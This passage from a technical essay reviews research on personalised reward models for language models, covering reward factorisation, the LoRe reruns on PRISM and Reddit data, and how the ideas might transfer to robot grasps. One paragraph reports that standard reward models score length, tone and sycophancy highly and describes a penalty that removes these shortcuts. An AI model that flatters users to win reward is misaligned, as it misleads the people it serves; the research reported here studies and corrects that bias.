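so it depends on the same product $o^\top o'$ as the linear kernel. With a length scale of 3, products of 0, 0.5 and 1 give covariances of 0.895, 0.946 and 1, which is almost a straight line. With a length scale of 0.3, a product of 0.5 gives only 0.004, and each comparison affects little beyond near-copies of the two replies. A comparison of linear and Gaussian process heads would therefore depend heavily on the length scale, as the paper cup example did.

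### A few comparisons from a new user

A new user's four comparisons cannot determine 4,096 weights, but other people's comparisons can reduce the number of weights to learn. Reward factorisation assumes that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few components:

$$R_u(o)=\mathbf{w}_u^\top A\,o.$$

The matrix $A$ maps the embedding to a few component scores, which might correspond to brevity or formality. Many users' comparisons determine $A$, so the new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights $\mathbf{w}_u$. If those weights have an independent Gaussian prior, the kernel is proportional to $o^\top A^\top A\,o'$, a linear version of the projected kernel $k(Ax,Ax')$ that Duvenaud describes. Six ratings of a box could not determine such a projection, but here the data for it come from other people.

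*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this method in which a trained neural network produces the component scores. One of its datasets has 84 simulated users, each a language model playing a person with two assigned traits, such as a preference for short replies. For new simulated users and new prompts, the personalised replies beat the original model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. A separate reward model for each user did poorly with so few answers. On a version of PRISM with extra answers from language models, using more than six components improved results little with 40 answers per user.

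Choosing which questions to ask also reduced the number needed. When questions targeted the most uncertain mixture of weights, 15 answers gave the same accuracy as more than 40 answers to random questions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found a similar reduction with a different method, with about two chosen questions being as useful as about eight random ones.

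Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons and then judged 15 more pairs. They preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's default reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging because the components came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers did not judge replies personalised for somebody else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

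### Conflicting results on real users

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, test the fitted function more cleanly, because their method and their baseline both use linear layers on the same fixed 4,096-dimensional embeddings. The baseline is a single Bradley–Terry reward shared by all users. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later reran both methods with a smaller language model, which they fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy on new users' held-out comparisons.

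| Dataset | Comparisons per new user in the original test | Shared reward, original | LoRe, original | Shared reward, rerun | LoRe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Reddit summaries, real users | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |

The original PRISM result is surprising because four comparisons convey at most four bits, enough to assign a person to one of 16 types. The training set was also small, with about 2,500 comparisons from 643 users, whereas $A$ has 8,192 entries even with only two components.

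In the rerun, the ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared. Weaker features could be part of the reason, but probably not all of it, because the shared reward was about as accurate in both studies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also reports that LoRe and several other personalised methods failed to beat the shared reward on PRISM. Both results come from papers promoting rival methods, but they agree, so the claim that four comparisons are enough for a real person now looks doubtful.

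The Reddit result holds up better, though the gain shrank from 6.2 points to 2.0. These users gave 50 comparisons each, and *One Adapts to Any* also finds clearer gains on the Reddit data for methods that use a person's past comparisons as input. More data from other people also helped the shared reward, whose accuracy on new users rose from 60.0% to 64.3% when Bose and colleagues increased the comparisons from each training user from 100 to 150. LoRe's lead then fell to 2.4 points.

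Accuracies are highest on the PersonalLLM dataset, but its simulated users are mixtures of ten existing reward models. Factorisation assumes that preferences have this mixture structure, so results on the dataset cannot show whether real users' preferences have it.

Lee and colleagues' own method represents a user by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single set of weights. It reached 61.6% for new PRISM users, 1.4 points above the shared reward. Without one part of its training objective, accuracy fell to 58.1%, so the small gain depends on how they fitted the model. The method estimates a variance $\sigma_i^2$ from each comparison separately and combines them as

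$$\sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Four comparisons with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.25, whether they agree or conflict. The variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has the same limitation.

Better general-purpose features do not remove the need for personal data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that current reward models predict individual preferences poorly and that larger models are not reliably better. Personal data is also not enough without components shared across users. In *EXACT* (2026), separate reward models for ten PRISM users, each fitted to about 20 comparisons, were right only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the language model.

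### New kinds of prompt

Most of these tests use new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, so they are more like a new jar than a new kind of object. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) tests reward models outside their training distribution on the RM-Bench benchmark. The scores of a standard Bradley–Terry model rose strongly with reply length and were also correlated with tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With the same underlying language model, a penalty on these shortcuts brought the correlations close to zero. The penalised model also had the best overall accuracy, by a moderate margin, although some of the models it was compared with were trained on different data.

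Fine-tuning can also damage features that would have helped with other prompts. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses this by regularising the network's internal representation. Sun, Shen and Ton describe this as using text generation to regularise the embeddings, and cite the paper as evidence that it improves reward models. Marta and colleagues had a similar aim when they froze a robot's original reward network and learned only a small addition to it.

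Replies to different prompts can also be compared. Comparisons within a single prompt do not determine the overall level of its rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton also show that replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of their examples, a judge correctly labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs, and 72.5% of pairs from different prompts if average quality varies as much between prompts as individual replies vary within one.

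In the experiments, such comparisons led to better choices of reply, especially when replies to the same prompt were very similar. However, the judge was a reward model, and a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

### From replies to physical objects

Reward factorisation could also work for grasps. Comparisons from many people could determine components such as firmness, levelness and distance from a lens, and a new owner's comparisons would set their weights. The reward head might need to be more flexible than the linear heads used for text. A text embedding has thousands of features, some of which may already represent curved or combined effects. Robot rewards often have only a few simple features, so the advantage that Bıyık and colleagues found for Gaussian processes on curved rewards may matter more for them.

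The language experiments are weaker evidence about missing features because a person judging a reply reads the same text that the language model processes. When judging a grasp, a person may see wet paint that the force sensors cannot detect. Choosing the best of 500 finished replies is also easier than finding a new set of joint angles for a pestle.

Generalising to new users also differs from generalising to new objects. Bose and colleagues change the person, while the meaning of each component stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues change the prompt as well, but a short reply is short whatever the subject. Whether a grip is firm enough depends on the object, because a force that holds a jam jar securely may be too weak to hold a full two-litre bottle. A component learned from jars would then give the wrong score for the grip on the bottle, and no choice of personal weights would correct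 it.
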